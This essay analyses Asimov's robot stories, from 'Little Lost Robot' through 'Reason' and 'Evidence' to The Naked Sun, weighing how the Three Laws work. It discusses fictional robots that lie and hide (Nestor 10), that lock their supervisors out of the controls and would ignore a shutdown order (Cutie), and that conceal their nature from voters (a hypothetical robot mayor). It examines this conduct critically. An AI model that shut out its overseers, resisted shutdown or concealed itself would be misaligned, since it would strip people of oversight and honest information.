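The rest of her evidence is weaker. Black complains that the Nestors are irritatingly calm and correct people they think are wrong, and he says other technicians have the same trouble. But he is comparing them with the station's simpler robots and has never worked with a standard NS-2, so he can't know whether their manner comes from the altered First Law or from their greater intelligence. When Bogert interviews the other modified robots, he finds them unusually friendly, although they like to show off their knowledge. They have the same brain design as Nestor 10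 and apparently haven't tried to harm anybody. Black's insults and about a week of pursuit may have affected Nestor 10 as much as the altered First Law did.

Secrecy made the trouble much worse. Because of it, the robots have no serial numbers, the computers are off limits, and Calvin, the company's best robopsychologist, had no chance to object to the design. The technicians also kept their complaints from Kallner because they weren't sure how he would react. Bogert refuses to show Calvin his completed analysis of the modified robots' stability. He says it shows a very small chance of breakdown in extreme circumstances, and he won't give her an argument for destroying the other modified robots. She suspects he is protecting his chances of becoming the permanent director.

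Secrecy does help in one respect. Kallner explains that U.S. Robots left the physics out of all NS-2s because people might have wondered why robots in unrelated jobs knew it. If every NS-2 had known the physics, the final test wouldn't have worked.

Most of the blame still belongs to the change to the First Law. It creates the gap that Calvin describes, apparently makes the brain less stable, and prevents the searchers from using a human in danger to draw the robot out. Less secrecy would have made Nestor 10 easier to find, but a robot with a serial number could still drop a weight and decide not to catch it. The managers thought they could remove the inaction clause without affecting the ban on harm, and they kept the change secret from anyone who might have corrected them.

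Other writers have also reduced the First Law. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Roger MacBride Allen's authorized sequels, beginning with *Isaac Asimov's Caliban* (1993), include a faction of "New Law" robots that lack the inaction clause. The same entry calls a variant in Terry Pratchett's comic novel *Going Postal* (2004) "highly plausible". Pratchett's golems may not harm people unless a "Duly Constituted Authority" orders it. Kallner's government asked for a smaller exception, but it was just as confident that an official purpose justified one.

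### Would a narrower exception have worked?

The managers wanted robots to ignore one small, familiar risk, but their change removed the robots' duty to prevent harm of any kind, including harm from radiation, fire or actions the robots had begun themselves. A more limited rule could have kept most of the protection.

The modified First Law could also require a robot to prevent harm from anything it has set in motion. Nestor 10 would then have to catch a weight it had dropped, but could leave a technician in a gamma field. This would close the gap Calvin describes. However, the robot could still stand by while a technician choked, and its brain might not be any more stable.

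The station could also have left the robots unmodified and fitted the gamma equipment with a timer that switched it off after half an hour, which would have protected a technician who lost track of time. But the first test suggests that standard robots might have run in anyway, since they kept jumping even though the beam knocked the weight aside every time.

A better solution would have been to keep the inaction clause and let robots weigh the size of a risk. Suppose the push to rescue someone equals the chance of serious injury multiplied by 100, and a firm order to stay out has a strength of 1.

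| Situation | Chance of serious injury | Push to rescue | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A technician enters a moderate field | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | Obeys the order and stays out |
| He is still there after half an hour | 1 in 2 | 50 | Goes in |
| A weight is about to hit someone | Almost certain | Nearly 100 | Catches it |

With these numbers, the robot leaves technicians alone while they work and steps in if one forgets to leave. It also catches the weight, whatever it intended when it let go. Under a strict ranking, the push of 0.1 would override the order, which was the managers' original problem.

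In *The Robots of Dawn*, Asimov gives later robots a rule of this kind. In a passage that Clarke quotes, harm through action "outweighs, in general, harm through passivity" when other things are about equal. The inaction clause still counts, but less than the ban on direct harm. Halving the table's figures for rescue would not change any of the robot's three decisions.

This approach has drawbacks. A robot that underestimates a danger will let someone get hurt whom an old-fashioned robot would have dragged to safety. The robot would also have to survive going in, so it still couldn't rescue anyone from a strong gamma field. Perhaps the engineers of 2029 couldn't build a brain that made such comparisons reliably. The managers never mention an attempt, and Kallner describes only two choices, changing the First Law or doing without robots.

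Two weeks after Calvin's arrival, the ship leaves with its sixty-two standard robots and a false explanation for the delay. Kallner agrees to destroy the remaining modified robots. He says the station will manage with normal ones or, if necessary, with none.

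## "Reason": correct work from a false belief

In "Little Lost Robot", a false belief about electric cables keeps sixty-two sound robots from attempting a rescue. The robot in "Reason" (1941) holds much stranger false beliefs, but they lead him to do exactly what the people of Earth need.

Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan are working on Solar Station #5, which beams the Sun's energy to the planets. People once ran these stations without robots, but heat, radiation and electron storms made the work difficult, so robots took over everything except two supervisory jobs. QT-1, or Cutie, is the first robot meant to do those jobs too. The men assembled him a week ago from parts sent from Earth. If he can run the station alone, nobody will need to visit it again except to bring spare parts.

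Cutie doesn't believe Powell's account of the robot's origin, so Powell opens a shutter and shows him the stars. Cutie sees a black material behind the glass with bright dots on it, and knows that the station sends beams to some of them. Powell explains that the black is empty space and that three billion people live on one of the dots. Cutie finds this absurdly complicated and leaves to work out the truth for himself.

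### Cutie's argument

Two days later he announces his conclusions. His argument runs like this:

1. He thinks, so he exists. (Powell groans at this echo of the philosopher René Descartes.)
2. Something must have caused him to exist.
3. Humans are inferior to him. They are soft and weak, they burn food inefficiently for energy, they regularly fall unconscious, and small changes in temperature or air pressure impair them. He is made of strong metal, never sleeps and uses electricity with almost no waste.
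4. No being can create another being superior to itself.
5. So humans did not create him.
6. His creator must be more powerful than he is. Everyone on the station serves the energy converter, so the converter must be his creator. He calls it the Master.

Cutie then fits the station's history to this conclusion. Powell has told him that humans ran the station first, that robots later did the routine work, and that Cutie came last. Cutie accepts this account, but he thinks the Master made humans first because they were easiest to make, then replaced them with better and better servants.

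Cutie's conclusion that humans didn't make him follows from his premises, but the premise that no being can create its superior is weak. He calls it self-evident and doesn't argue for it. His list of human defects is accurate, but it covers only durability and efficiency. People need knowledge and tools to build a robot, and they can have both even though they are soft and need sleep.

Cutie's case that the converter made him is weaker still. He considers only things inside the station, and he assumes that whatever everyone serves must have made them. He has no evidence that the converter can think or build anything. He demands reasons from Powell but doesn't hold his own theory to the same standard.

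### Why the evidence doesn't move him

The men try several kinds of evidence, and Cutie has an answer to each:

| What the men point to | Cutie's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Some dots become disks in a telescope, as nearby worlds would | The telescope magnifies them so that he can aim the beams more exactly |
| The stars don't become disks | No beams go to them, so they need no magnification |
| The telescope shows many more stars | It's an optical illusion, and reason is more reliable than the senses |
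| The beams must have a purpose | The Master has his own purposes, which nobody should question |
| The library's books explain everything | The Master created the books for humans, who can't reason and need a story to believe |

Donovan then suggests building another robot in front of Cutie. The men spend three hours assembling a simple model, put in its brain and switch it on. It gets up and asks where it should start work. Cutie is unimpressed and says they have only put together parts that the Master created.

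Cutie has a point, because the brain is the most complicated part of the robot and Donovan lifted it ready-made out of a sealed container. The demonstration proves that the men could have assembled Cutie, which is all Powell originally claimed. It doesn't prove that humans designed the parts, and the men can't design a brain on a space station.

A visit to Earth might have convinced Cutie, but the law forbids it. In the original text, published in Astounding Science-Fiction in 1941, no intelligent robot may exist on an inhabited planet, so the stations receive their robots in pieces. In the 1950 book, Asimov limits the ban to Earth and adds that shipping parts prevents finished robots from wandering off before they leave. In both versions, this precaution to protect people on Earth means that Cutie first becomes conscious on the station and has no memory of anywhere else.

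Powell decides that arguing with Cutie is hopeless because they start from different postulates. With the right ones, he says, "You can prove anything you want by coldly logical reason". This is too generous to Cutie, because only Powell's beliefs could be shown to be wrong. Powell tells Donovan that they'll find out whether Earth exists when the relief ship comes. When the men leave, Cutie assumes that they are about to stop existing, and he concludes that their faith in Earth is a kind illusion that he shouldn't disturb.

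An observation counts against a belief only if the belief makes that observation less likely. Since the Master might want anything, for reasons nobody may ask about, every observation fits Cutie's belief in him. Cutie therefore starts from a bad assumption and also reasons in a way that protects it from everything he might learn later.

Cutie is only a week old and has never been outside the station. To him, Powell's account is a very large claim supported by books and dots of light. After a few bad days, even Donovan asks Powell whether the robot might be right.

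### The storm

Cutie converts the other robots. Donovan finds twenty of them kneeling in front of a tube that helps power the beam to Mars. They tell him, in words modeled on the Muslim profession of faith, that there is no Master but the Master and that QT-1 is his prophet. Donovan orders them to get up and clean the tube. One stands when he shoves it, but none starts work. When he spits on the tube, Cutie calls it sacrilege and bars both men from the control room and the engine room.

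He does this without malice. He tells the men he is fond of them and promises them food, clothing and shelter for the rest of their lives, which he expects to be short now that they have no function.

But Powell has just worked out that an electron storm will pass directly through the beam to Earth. A shift in direction of as little as a hundredth of a millisecond of arc can put the beam far enough out of focus to burn hundreds of square miles. Over the distance from the Sun to Earth, that angle would move the end of the beam by only about seven meters, so the destruction would have to come from the beam spreading out rather than missing its target.

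The storm arrives early and lasts for hours. The men watch from a window but can't tell whether the beam is on target, because even a fatal deviation would be invisible. Afterward Cutie brings Powell the day's readings, apparently to cheer him up. They show that Cutie kept the beam on target to within a ten-thousandth of a millisecond, an error a hundred times smaller than the dangerous one.

Powell tells Cutie that the robot kept the beam in focus. "Focus?" Cutie asks. "What's that?" He says that he only kept the dials at equilibrium, as the Master wished, and is annoyed to hear about Earth again.

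### Powell's decision

Powell has never seen anyone handle a storm as well as Cutie did, and he decides to do nothing about the robot. Donovan asks how they can trust Cutie with the station if he doesn't believe in Earth. Powell answers that Cutie works from dials, instruments and graphs, which is "all we ever followed," and that his beliefs make no difference if he can do the job.

Powell even suggests spreading Cutie's religion. New QT robots would come to the station one at a time, spend up to a week learning it from Cutie, and then leave to run other stations.

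Some of this is sensible, because Cutie's job is to keep the beam steady, and he does it under conditions that frighten two experienced men. People also do many things correctly without understanding them. *Rationalism vs. Empiricism*, a UNC Charlotte course page, compares Cutie to people who use mobile phones and know nothing about satellites or towers. Powell doesn't have much choice in any case, since the robots no longer obey him and could easily overpower him.

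Powell does have a choice about what to tell the next crew. Franz Muller, who is taking over, says he won't let the new robot touch the controls unless it's good. Powell, who dislikes him, replies that it is "pretty good" and that Muller won't have to bother much with the controls. This is a good joke, but Powell doesn't tell Muller, who needs the information most, that the robot has locked two supervisors out of the control room and regards Earth as imaginary.

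### Where the creed and the truth disagree

Whether Powell is right that Cutie's beliefs make no difference depends on what the station might have to do. In much of its ordinary work, a robot that worships the converter and one that understands it would act alike:

| Situation | If the beam supplies Earth | If the beam serves the Master |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A storm disturbs the beam | Keep the dials steady, to protect people | Keep the dials steady, because the Master wishes it |
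| A part wears out | Replace it, so that the power continues | Replace it, to keep the Master in good order |
| New parts arrive | Install them | Install them, since the Master has provided them |

Suppose a fire breaks out at the receiving station on Earth, and the crew there radio an order to shut off the beam. Someone who knew what the beam was for would shut it off, but Cutie would have no reason to, because he doesn't believe Earth exists and would take the message for another human delusion. He would keep the dials at equilibrium, and the more precisely he did so, the more energy the beam would deliver to the fire.

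Cutie would behave just as badly if Earth moved the receiver fifty miles away and asked him to move the beam, or if a faulty instrument showed a perfect reading while the beam burned a city. A human operator who heard about the city would stop trusting the dial. Cutie would keep trusting it because he takes its reading as the Master's will, not as a measurement of something else that could be wrong.

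Powell's remark that he and Donovan only ever followed the dials is flawed because they used the dials to learn about the beam and would have stopped following them if they had become misleading. Nobody had reason to notice the difference between this and simply following the dials while the instruments were accurate and people on Earth wanted the beam exactly where it was.

The storm therefore tells Powell less than he thinks. Suppose that Muller learns about the religion and considers it as likely as not that Cutie would shut off the beam if Earth asked. A robot that would do so and a robot that wouldn't are equally good at storms, and each succeeds, say, 99 times in 100. After twenty successful storms, Muller should be much more confident that Cutie is skilled. But he should still think the odds of a shutdown are even, because both kinds of robot were equally likely to produce that record.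 ("Evidence" raises a similar difficulty about judging character from conduct.)

A robot like Cutie might still be the safer choice, depending on how often each kind of trouble occurs. If the station met ten storms a year and Earth urgently needed the beam off once every twenty years, a human crew that lost control in one storm in a thousand would cause a disaster about once a century. Cutie, who never loses control but ignores every order to shut down, would cause one every twenty years. But if the human crew lost control in one storm in fifty, it would cause a disaster every five years, and Cutie would be much safer. Powell doesn't make this comparison, and he has seen only one storm.

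Engineers could reduce the danger without changing Cutie's beliefs. He obeys instruments, so they could connect Earth's emergency signal to a dial that swings out of equilibrium whenever Earth needs the beam off. Cutie would then see shutting it down as the Master's will. There is some evidence in the story that this would work. After Cutie has announced his religion, Powell still plans to flash him a signal to cut the beam to Mars, and in the Astounding Science-Fiction version Donovan sees the beam break moments before the robots kneel.

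But such a dial covers only the emergencies its designers foresaw. An operator who knows that people live at the other end of the beam can also handle some that were unforeseen. A robot that doesn't know what its work is for also depends entirely on whoever arranges that work, a weakness that a criminal exploits in *The Naked Sun*.

### The Laws in the 1950 version

Asimov wrote "Reason" in October and November 1940, a few weeks before he and Campbell discussed the three rules. The magazine story accordingly doesn't state them. When he revised it for *I, Robot*, he added them in three places:

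| Passage | 1941 | 1950 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Powell feels nervous about Cutie | The brain's designers excluded anything that might lead to anger or hate, but "Anything could happen" | The Three Laws hold, "So QT-1 was safe!", though calculations on paper are not much comfort |
| Donovan complains under guard | He says the robots are guaranteed to be subordinate, and Powell replies that they are, to their Master | He says the Second Law makes them obey humans, and Powell replies that there must be some reason why they don't |
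| Powell explains Cutie after the storm | Cutie follows the instruments, as the men did | Cutie follows the instruments, and the First Law made him shut the men out |

The 1941 version is consistent. The makers built robots that serve faithfully, but the robots now serve the Master instead of them. The Master's supposed wishes match Earth's needs largely by luck, and Powell is relieved that they do.

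In the 1950 version this doesn't work, because a robot that disobeys humans for the sake of a machine breaks the Second Law. So Asimov has Powell argue that Cutie was protecting people all along, "whether he knows it or not". An unsteady beam would kill people, and Cutie is sure he can keep it steadier than the men can, so the First Law requires him to keep them away from the controls, even against their orders.

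But a robot can hardly be protecting people it doesn't believe exist. In the earlier cases, the First Law's requirements depend on what the robot thinks is happening. Speedy doesn't know that lives depend on the selenium, and the standard robots in "Little Lost Robot" don't try to save a man from a falling weight because they think they can't reach him.

Cutie's behavior is also hard to reconcile with Powell's explanation. He shuts the men out immediately after Donovan spits on the tube, which he calls sacrilege, and he has to ask what focus is. He does believe that two human beings exist, Powell and Donovan, and he expects them to stop existing soon, so the First Law's inaction clause should make him try to save them. Instead he sadly says goodbye as they leave for what he thinks is their end. Perhaps he considers it unavoidable, or doesn't count it as harm because the Master will reward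 them. But then his interpretation of the First Law depends on his religion, and a robot with a different religion might interpret it in a much worse way.

A defender of the revision could reply that the Laws work below the level of belief. Engineers built them into Cutie's brain before he had any opinions, so they might push him to keep the beam steady while he consciously explains his actions in religious terms. Similarly, a person may sincerely deny that ghosts exist and still avoid the graveyard at night.

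This reply has one real attraction, which is that it explains a coincidence. Cutie could have concluded that the Master wanted silence, or wanted the beams off. Out of everything he might have believed, he settled on a creed that makes him look after the beam with extraordinary care. If the First Law was shaping his conclusions, that is no accident. (His designers also built him to run the station, which might explain it without the First Law.)

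The reply can also explain why the robots ignored the falling weight. They could not have known that the cables were safe. Cutie, by contrast, has heard Powell's account of Earth and read every book in the library, so the facts may be somewhere in his brain even though he rejects them. But his question about focus suggests that he never learned what an unsteady beam does, and neither man tells him plainly that the storm could kill people.

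The two readings lead to different predictions about how Cutie would respond to the fire on Earth. If only his creed guides him, he ignores the order to shut off the beam. If the First Law also guides him without his knowing it, he should turn the beam off when told that people are burning, and he would probably explain that the Master no longer wanted it sent there. Powell could have tested this by telling Cutie that people would die unless the beam to Earth went off for a minute, but he went to bed without doing so.

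## "Evidence": telling a law-bound robot from a good person

Powell couldn't tell from Cutie's work in a storm how the robot would behave in a different kind of emergency. In "Evidence" (1946), people have to judge from a politician's conduct whether he is a robot at all.

Stephen Byerley, a forty-year-old district attorney, is running for mayor of an American city in 2032. Francis Quinn, a political boss who never runs for office, wants to stop him. Quinn's investigators have never seen Byerley eat, drink or sleep, so Quinn concludes that he is a robot. Quinn believes the real Byerley lost his legs, face and voice in a car accident that killed his wife. In this theory, the real Byerley then obtained a positronic brain, grew a human-looking body around it and sent the robot out under his own name. He supposedly still lives in the house, posing as John, the candidate's disabled old teacher.

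Quinn has no proof, so he puts pressure on U.S. Robots to find some. The law bans robots from inhabited worlds, and the company is the only maker of positronic robots. It leases them instead of selling them, so it is responsible for whatever they do. Quinn suggests the public might believe that the company wanted to get people used to a robot mayor so it could then offer them robot butlers. Alfred Lanning, now semi-retired, admits that the company has experimented with growing human flesh over an artificial skeleton, but without a brain inside. He and Susan Calvin go to see Byerley.

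### The apple and the X-ray

Byerley points out that he may still eat even though Quinn's investigators have not seen him do it. He says he sleeps little and dislikes eating in company. Lanning asks him to eat one meal in a restaurant in front of witnesses, and Byerley declines. Then he guesses that Calvin has brought food. She takes an apple out of her purse, and he bites into it and swallows.

Lanning is relieved, but Calvin says the apple proves nothing, because anyone who could copy human skin, eyes and hands so well would also have given the robot some way to eat in an emergency. The apple rules out only a carelessly made robot, which would not have looked this human anyway.

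A public meal would still have satisfied Lanning, who only wants to protect the company. Byerley refuses because he thinks he can use the accusation. Later he more or less thanks Quinn for turning him from an obscure lawyer into a world figure.

Calvin tells Quinn that there are two ways to prove Byerley a robot. One is physical, by dissection or X-ray, and the other is psychological. Quinn tries the physical way first. A man named Harroway arrives at Byerley's house with two policemen, a search warrant and an X-ray machine, and Byerley takes the warrant apart:

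1. It covers a house, its outbuildings and its grounds. Byerley's insides are not part of the premises.
2. Byerley is a citizen with a right of privacy, which an X-ray would violate.
3. Harroway objects that a robot has no right of privacy. Byerley agrees, but the warrant describes the house as belonging to him, and a robot can't own property. The warrant itself therefore treats him as human.
4. If Quinn obtains a warrant that avoids this mistake, Byerley will sue. Quinn will then have to prove that he is a robot from the evidence he already has, or pay heavy damages.

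The last step leaves Quinn stuck, because he can't get an X-ray without the proof he needs the X-ray to provide. This is sensible law, since otherwise Quinn could cancel anyone's rights with an accusation. But the rule only settles who has to prove what, and it would protect a robot as well as it protects a man.

Harroway secretly takes an X-ray anyway, but it comes out overexposed because Byerley is wearing a shield. Byerley says he is defending his privacy on principle, as he will defend other people's when he is mayor, and Quinn replies that nobody will believe it. The shield is probably the best evidence Quinn ever finds, since a robot would need one and few people would think of wearing one. Still, Byerley had good reason to expect an illegal X-ray like the one Harroway took.

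### A test that works in one direction

Calvin bases the psychological method on the Three Laws. She says that nobody can build a positronic brain without them, so if Byerley breaks any of them, he is not a robot. Keeping them all would not settle the question, because "he may be a robot, and may simply be a very good man". Quinn complains that she can never prove Byerley is a robot. She answers that she may be able to prove he isn't, but Quinn says that isn't the proof he wants.

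The logic is sound if robots never break the Laws. Every robot would then pass the test, so anyone who failed would have to be human, though some humans would pass too. The weak point is Calvin's premise that robots always obey the Laws. Speedy leaves a clear order undone for hours, and Cutie locks his supervisors out of the control room. In the book's chronology, Calvin has also already met Nestor 10, a robot with an altered First Law, although Asimov published that story six months after "Evidence". The alteration was a government secret, which may be why she doesn't mention it to Quinn. But Quinn thinks Byerley is a robot that somebody built in secret, and such a robot might have altered Laws too.

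Breaches of the Second Law are especially hard to recognize. Byerley refuses Lanning's request to eat in public, and before a speech he ignores his campaign manager, who tells him to put his notes down and stay inside. Taken literally, Calvin's rule would make either refusal proof that he is human. Calvin hears him refuse Lanning and rightly doesn't conclude this, because John could have given him earlier and firmer orders. An observer who doesn't know about those orders can't tell whether a robot is breaking the Second Law or obeying someone else.

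Byerley calls the charge that he is a robot ridiculous and unproven, but he never says outright that he is human. Even if he did, that wouldn't prove it, because the Laws don't forbid lying, and the robots Herbie and Nestor 10 both lie.

### The robot as prosecutor

Lanning argues that Byerley can't be a robot because a prosecutor has people imprisoned and executed, which ought to be impossible for a robot. Quinn answers that Byerley boasts of never having prosecuted an innocent person, and has left scores of suspects untried because the evidence didn't satisfy him, although he could probably have persuaded a jury to convict them. Lanning replies that guilt makes no difference, because the First Law protects every human, "variety skunk, or variety angel".

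Calvin disagrees with Lanning. She says Byerley has killed nobody. He finds out facts about people who may be dangerous, which protects the greater number. The jury decides whether they are guilty, the judge passes sentence and the executioner carries it out. She has also looked into Byerley's career and found that he has never asked for the death penalty in a closing speech, has spoken in favor of abolishing it, and gives money to research on the brains of criminals, apparently because he would rather cure than punish them. She tells Quinn that only a robot or a very decent human being would act this way.

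Calvin's defense deals with the half of the First Law that forbids injuring people. The inaction clause is harder to satisfy, because Byerley knows that a conviction may end in an execution, yet he moves on to the next case. He could answer that murderers might kill again if he let them go. But that answer requires weighing one harm against another, which Herbie couldn't do eleven years earlier, and Calvin assumes without discussion that a robot of 2032 could.

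If a robot bound by the Three Laws could work as a prosecutor, Byerley's record is about what one would expect from it. He gets dangerous people off the streets and tries to keep their punishment as light as possible. Human lawyers who oppose the death penalty do the same, though, so his job doesn't settle whether he is human, as Lanning hoped it would.

### The blow

Quinn's charge becomes public about a week before the party convention and soon dominates public discussion. The Fundamentalists, who long for a simpler life and hate robots, threaten violence. Byerley decides to address a crowd of fifty thousand from a balcony while the rest of the world watches on screens.

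A thin man pushes his way to the front. Byerley waves off the policeman chasing the man and has a guard bring him up. "Hit me!" the man says, because a robot couldn't hit a human. Byerley says he has no reason to. When the man keeps taunting him, Byerley punches him on the chin and knocks him down. Byerley apologizes, asks for the man to be made comfortable indoors and says he wants to speak to him later. Calvin calls to a reporter, "He's human," as she drives away, and Byerley goes on to win the election.

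Shortly before Stephen Byerley takes office, Susan Calvin visits him after midnight and asks how he came to hit a heckler. He cheerfully explains that it was a trick. His own men had spread the rumor that he had never hit anyone, that he couldn't, and that failing to do so when provoked would prove he was a robot. Then he gave a provocative speech and waited for someone to challenge him.

Calvin says a robot may strike a human being without breaking the First Law only when "the human to be struck is merely another robot." John was away in the country for three months before the election, and if he built one robot, he could have built another. Lanning estimates that somebody with the right equipment would need about two months.

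Calvin's example of the madman with the burning house suggests another case in which a robot could hit a human. If a robot may kill one person to save several others, it might also punch someone to prevent something worse, such as a riot or Quinn's candidate becoming mayor. This would explain Byerley's punch without a second robot. But Calvin expects a robot to be badly disturbed by hurting someone even for a good reason, and Byerley calmly finishes his speech. If Byerley is a robot, Calvin's explanation that he hit another robot is better.

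Quinn has Byerley followed and X-rayed, but he apparently never asks who the heckler is, and nobody else in the story thinks of examining the man. If the heckler had parents, a job and old school friends, the blow would be strong evidence that Byerley was human. Quinn would have won if the man turned out to have appeared from nowhere that week. Byerley's order to take him indoors conveniently keeps doctors and reporters away from him, although a decent human candidate who had just knocked someone down would probably have said the same thing.

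### How much each test should count

The figures in this illustration are not from the story. At the start, 1,000 candidates look like Byerley and 100 of them are robots, so each has a 10% chance of being a robot. Each new fact rules out the candidates it doesn't fit.

| What people know | Robots left | Humans left | Chance of a robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about his conduct | 100 | 900 | 10% |
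| Spotless conduct, which 20% of the humans would match | 100 | 180 | About 36% |
| Spotless conduct, if all the humans are very good men | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The blow, which 5% of the robots would stage and 20% of the humans would strike | 5 | 180 | About 3% |
| The blow and John's absence | 5 | 45 | 10% |

In the second row, all 100 robots behave spotlessly because they have to, and so do 180 of the humans, so the chance that a spotless individual is a robot is 100 out of 280. Quinn reasons this way when he argues that hardly any politician is so good, so Byerley must be a machine. The third row shows Calvin's point that a robot and a very good man would have the same record, so Byerley's record can't show which of the two he is.

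The blow, by contrast, is evidence that Byerley is human. If we start again from a 10% chance that he is a robot, the blow leaves 5 robots and 180 humans, so the chance falls to 5 in 185, or about 3%. It would fall to zero only if no robot could ever stage a blow. Calvin's remark to the reporter implies that none could, but she takes this back after midnight.

John's absence then undoes the effect. Suppose a robot's maker always has to go away for months to build a second robot, while one human candidate in four would happen to have a housemate in the country at that time. All 5 robots remain, but 135 of the 180 humans drop out, so the chance that the candidate is a robot returns to 10%.

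The fourth row also assumes that humans hit hecklers fairly often, but a very good man might be as reluctant as a robot. If only 5% of very good men would throw the punch, that is 45 of the 900, and the chance is still 10%. The crowd accepts the punch as proof that Byerley is human, though the best humans would probably not have thrown it.

### Are the Laws ordinary ethics?

Calvin's rule depends on her claim that the Three Laws match the principles of many of the world's ethical systems. Everyone is supposed to have an instinct for self-preservation, which is the Third Law. Good people obey the law, follow custom, and listen to their doctor, their boss and their government, even when it is inconvenient or dangerous, which is the Second. They also love others as themselves and risk their lives to save them, which is the First. Clarke repeats the comparison with apparent approval, but Sorell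 (2017) takes the opposite view in *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines*.

One way to test the match is to give a good person and a robot the same unjust order. Suppose a housing official tells a clerk to take a dozen families off the waiting list because they supported the wrong candidate. A good clerk can refuse because the order is unfair, but a robot can refuse only under the First Law. Its answer therefore depends on what it counts as harm, and neither a narrow nor a broad definition captures what is wrong with the order. If harm means only bodily injury, the robot crosses out the names. If harm includes disappointment, as it does for Herbie, the robot refuses, but it would also have to refuse a fair order to turn away families who didn't qualify, because they would be just as disappointed.

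In another Asimov story that Clarke describes, a human suggests to a robot that some laws are unjust. The robot replies that an unjust law is a contradiction in terms, and it doesn't know the words "mercy" and "forgiveness". Byerley publicly opposes the death penalty, so he thinks a law can be wrong, which may be a sign that he is human. But a robot with no idea of justice could also object to executions under the First Law, because they kill people.

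Calvin also softens the Second Law by comparing it to deference to "proper authority", since the Law's wording doesn't mention authority. Clarke says the Law makes robots slaves, and on his reading it seems to require a robot to let someone dismantle it, or even to destroy itself, if ordered to. People who admire someone for dying to save a child wouldn't think much of a moral code that made him die because a stranger felt like ordering it.

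These differences suggest a test that nobody in the story tries. Instead of "Hit me!", the heckler could have shouted "Stand on one leg!" A good person has no duty to obey this and would probably ignore it, but a robot must obey unless a higher law or a stronger order prevents it. If Byerley had obeyed, Quinn would have had the evidence that Calvin told him he could never get. Keeping the Laws is therefore strong evidence that someone is a robot, but only when a good person would act differently.

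If John built Byerley, he surely would have foreseen that strangers might test him with orders, and told him to ignore them. So a robot could easily pass the test, but because of preparation, as with eating the apple, rather than because the Laws are the same as ethics.

### Would it matter to the voters?

Calvin is sorry to think that Byerley is human, because she believes a robot would make the best possible ruler. She says it couldn't harm people and would be "incapable of tyranny, of corruption, of stupidity, of prejudice". Byerley objects that a robot's brain is less complex than a human one, and she replies that it could have advisers, as human rulers do.

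Susan Calvin has a strong case for a robot mayor if voters care only about how the mayor will behave. An honest man has resisted the temptations he has met so far, but he may meet a bigger one in office. A robot that is unable to steal offers more security than a man who has chosen not to. People may admire the man more because he could have done otherwise, but the purpose of an election isn't to reward virtue.

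But Calvin claims much more than the Laws guarantee. The Laws don't cover stupidity or prejudice, and a robot that must obey human beings is easy to corrupt. A builder who knows the mayor is a robot can order it to sign a city contract, and the First Law will prevent this only if the contract would hurt somebody. John could protect the mayor with a strong standing order to ignore such people, but then the city would depend on the goodness of John, whom nobody elected.

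A good person also has an advantage when the rules are mistaken. Human officials sometimes see that a regulation is producing absurd results and refuse to apply it. A robot can at most refuse to apply city regulations that are harming people, and it can never set aside the Laws. If its makers defined harm badly, it will govern by that definition as long as it stays in office.

Calvin's description of how the ideal robot ruler would retire is also odd. She says it would leave after a decent term because it would hurt people to learn that a robot had governed them. For the same reason, it would have to conceal what it was from the first day of the campaign. Herbie treats people the same way when he tells them comforting lies. Voters might reasonably prefer an honest robot to Quinn's candidate, but a robot that reasons like this never gives them the choice. That makes it hard to call such a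 ruler incapable of tyranny, however kindly it rules.

The difference between a law-bound robot and a good person matters to voters, but less because of free will than because a robot may be taking someone's orders and has a reason to hide it. Voters usually judge a politician by his record and promises, which reveal neither.

### What the ending leaves open

The original version of the story, in Astounding Science-Fiction (1946), ends just after Calvin's remark about the second robot. She says she hopes to vote for Byerley again in five years, for a higher office. He chuckles and calls it "a somewhat farfetched idea", and the door closes without the reader learning whether he means the office or the robot.

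For the 1950 book, Asimov added a conversation between Calvin and the reporter interviewing her. She says no one can ever find out whether Byerley was a robot, but "I think he was." Byerley, who had become the first leader of a world government, had his body atomized when he decided to die, so there will never be legal proof. Calvin asks what difference it would make and tells the reporter that he is prejudiced against robots.

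Clarke goes further and summarizes the plot as a robot posing as a human candidate. Neither version states this, but the hints suggest it. In private, Byerley asks John whether his part went well, and John says there will be no trouble there. If Byerley is human, John must have been doing some other secret job in the country.

Asimov can keep readers guessing whether Byerley is human without having any robot break the First Law. If Byerley is human, the Law doesn't apply to his punch, and if he is a robot, he still hasn't harmed a human, provided Calvin is right that the heckler he hit was also a robot.

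Asimov commits himself to the possibility that a robot with the Three Laws could live among people for years, do a responsible job and win an election, and that the best expert on robots could not be sure from its behavior that it was a robot. He is not committed to Calvin's view that it makes no difference whether someone is such a robot or a good person. Calvin says in "Evidence" that she likes robots considerably better than human beings.

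A clear X-ray would have shown whether Byerley was a robot, so the ending doesn't imply that robots and good people are impossible to tell apart. The question stays open because he wears a shield against X-rays, knows privacy law and leaves no body to examine.

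## "The Naked Sun": murder through steps that are each harmless

In "Evidence", Susan Calvin would trust a robot to govern because the First Law prevents it from harming people. In *The Naked Sun* (1956), robots with the complete First Law help to kill one man and take part in attempts to kill two others, because they don't know what they are helping to do. Nobody has altered their brains, and the Laws don't conflict.

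The novel takes place on Solaria, a planet with 20,000 people and about 10,000 robots for each person. Solarians live on huge estates, alone or with a spouse, and find it disgusting to be in the same room as anyone else, so they talk by hologram. Robots do all the work. When somebody beats the scientist Rikaine Delmarre to death, the government sends for Elijah Baley, the New York detective from *The Caves of Steel*. His partner is R. Daneel Olivaw, a robot that the Solarians take for a man.

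Delmarre's wife, Gladia, was in the house when he died, and hardly anyone else could have come close enough to hit him. But she remembers nothing, and there is no weapon. The only witness is a household robot whose brain has failed because a human being came to harm in front of it.

Then Hannis Gruer, the head of security, takes a drink during a hologram call with Baley and collapses. Baley can only shout for Gruer's robots to help him. Gruer survives. No other human was on his estate, so robots must have brought him the poison, which the First Law seems to make impossible.

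### What Baley adds to the First Law

Baley takes the problem to Jothan Leebig, Delmarre's neighbor and Solaria's leading roboticist, and argues that the usual wording of the First Law fails to mention the robot's knowledge. He says the law should begin "A robot may do nothing that, to its knowledge, will harm a human being", and that the inaction clause should forbid a robot only to "knowingly allow" harm.

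The Law's usual wording seems to guarantee that no robot will ever injure anyone. Baley's version guarantees only that a robot will act safely if its beliefs are true. No robot could meet the stronger guarantee. A robot that serves soup can't be certain that nobody has tampered with the soup, and if it had to be certain, it would never serve any. Baley is therefore describing the Law that robots already follow in earlier stories such as "Runaround", not weakening it.

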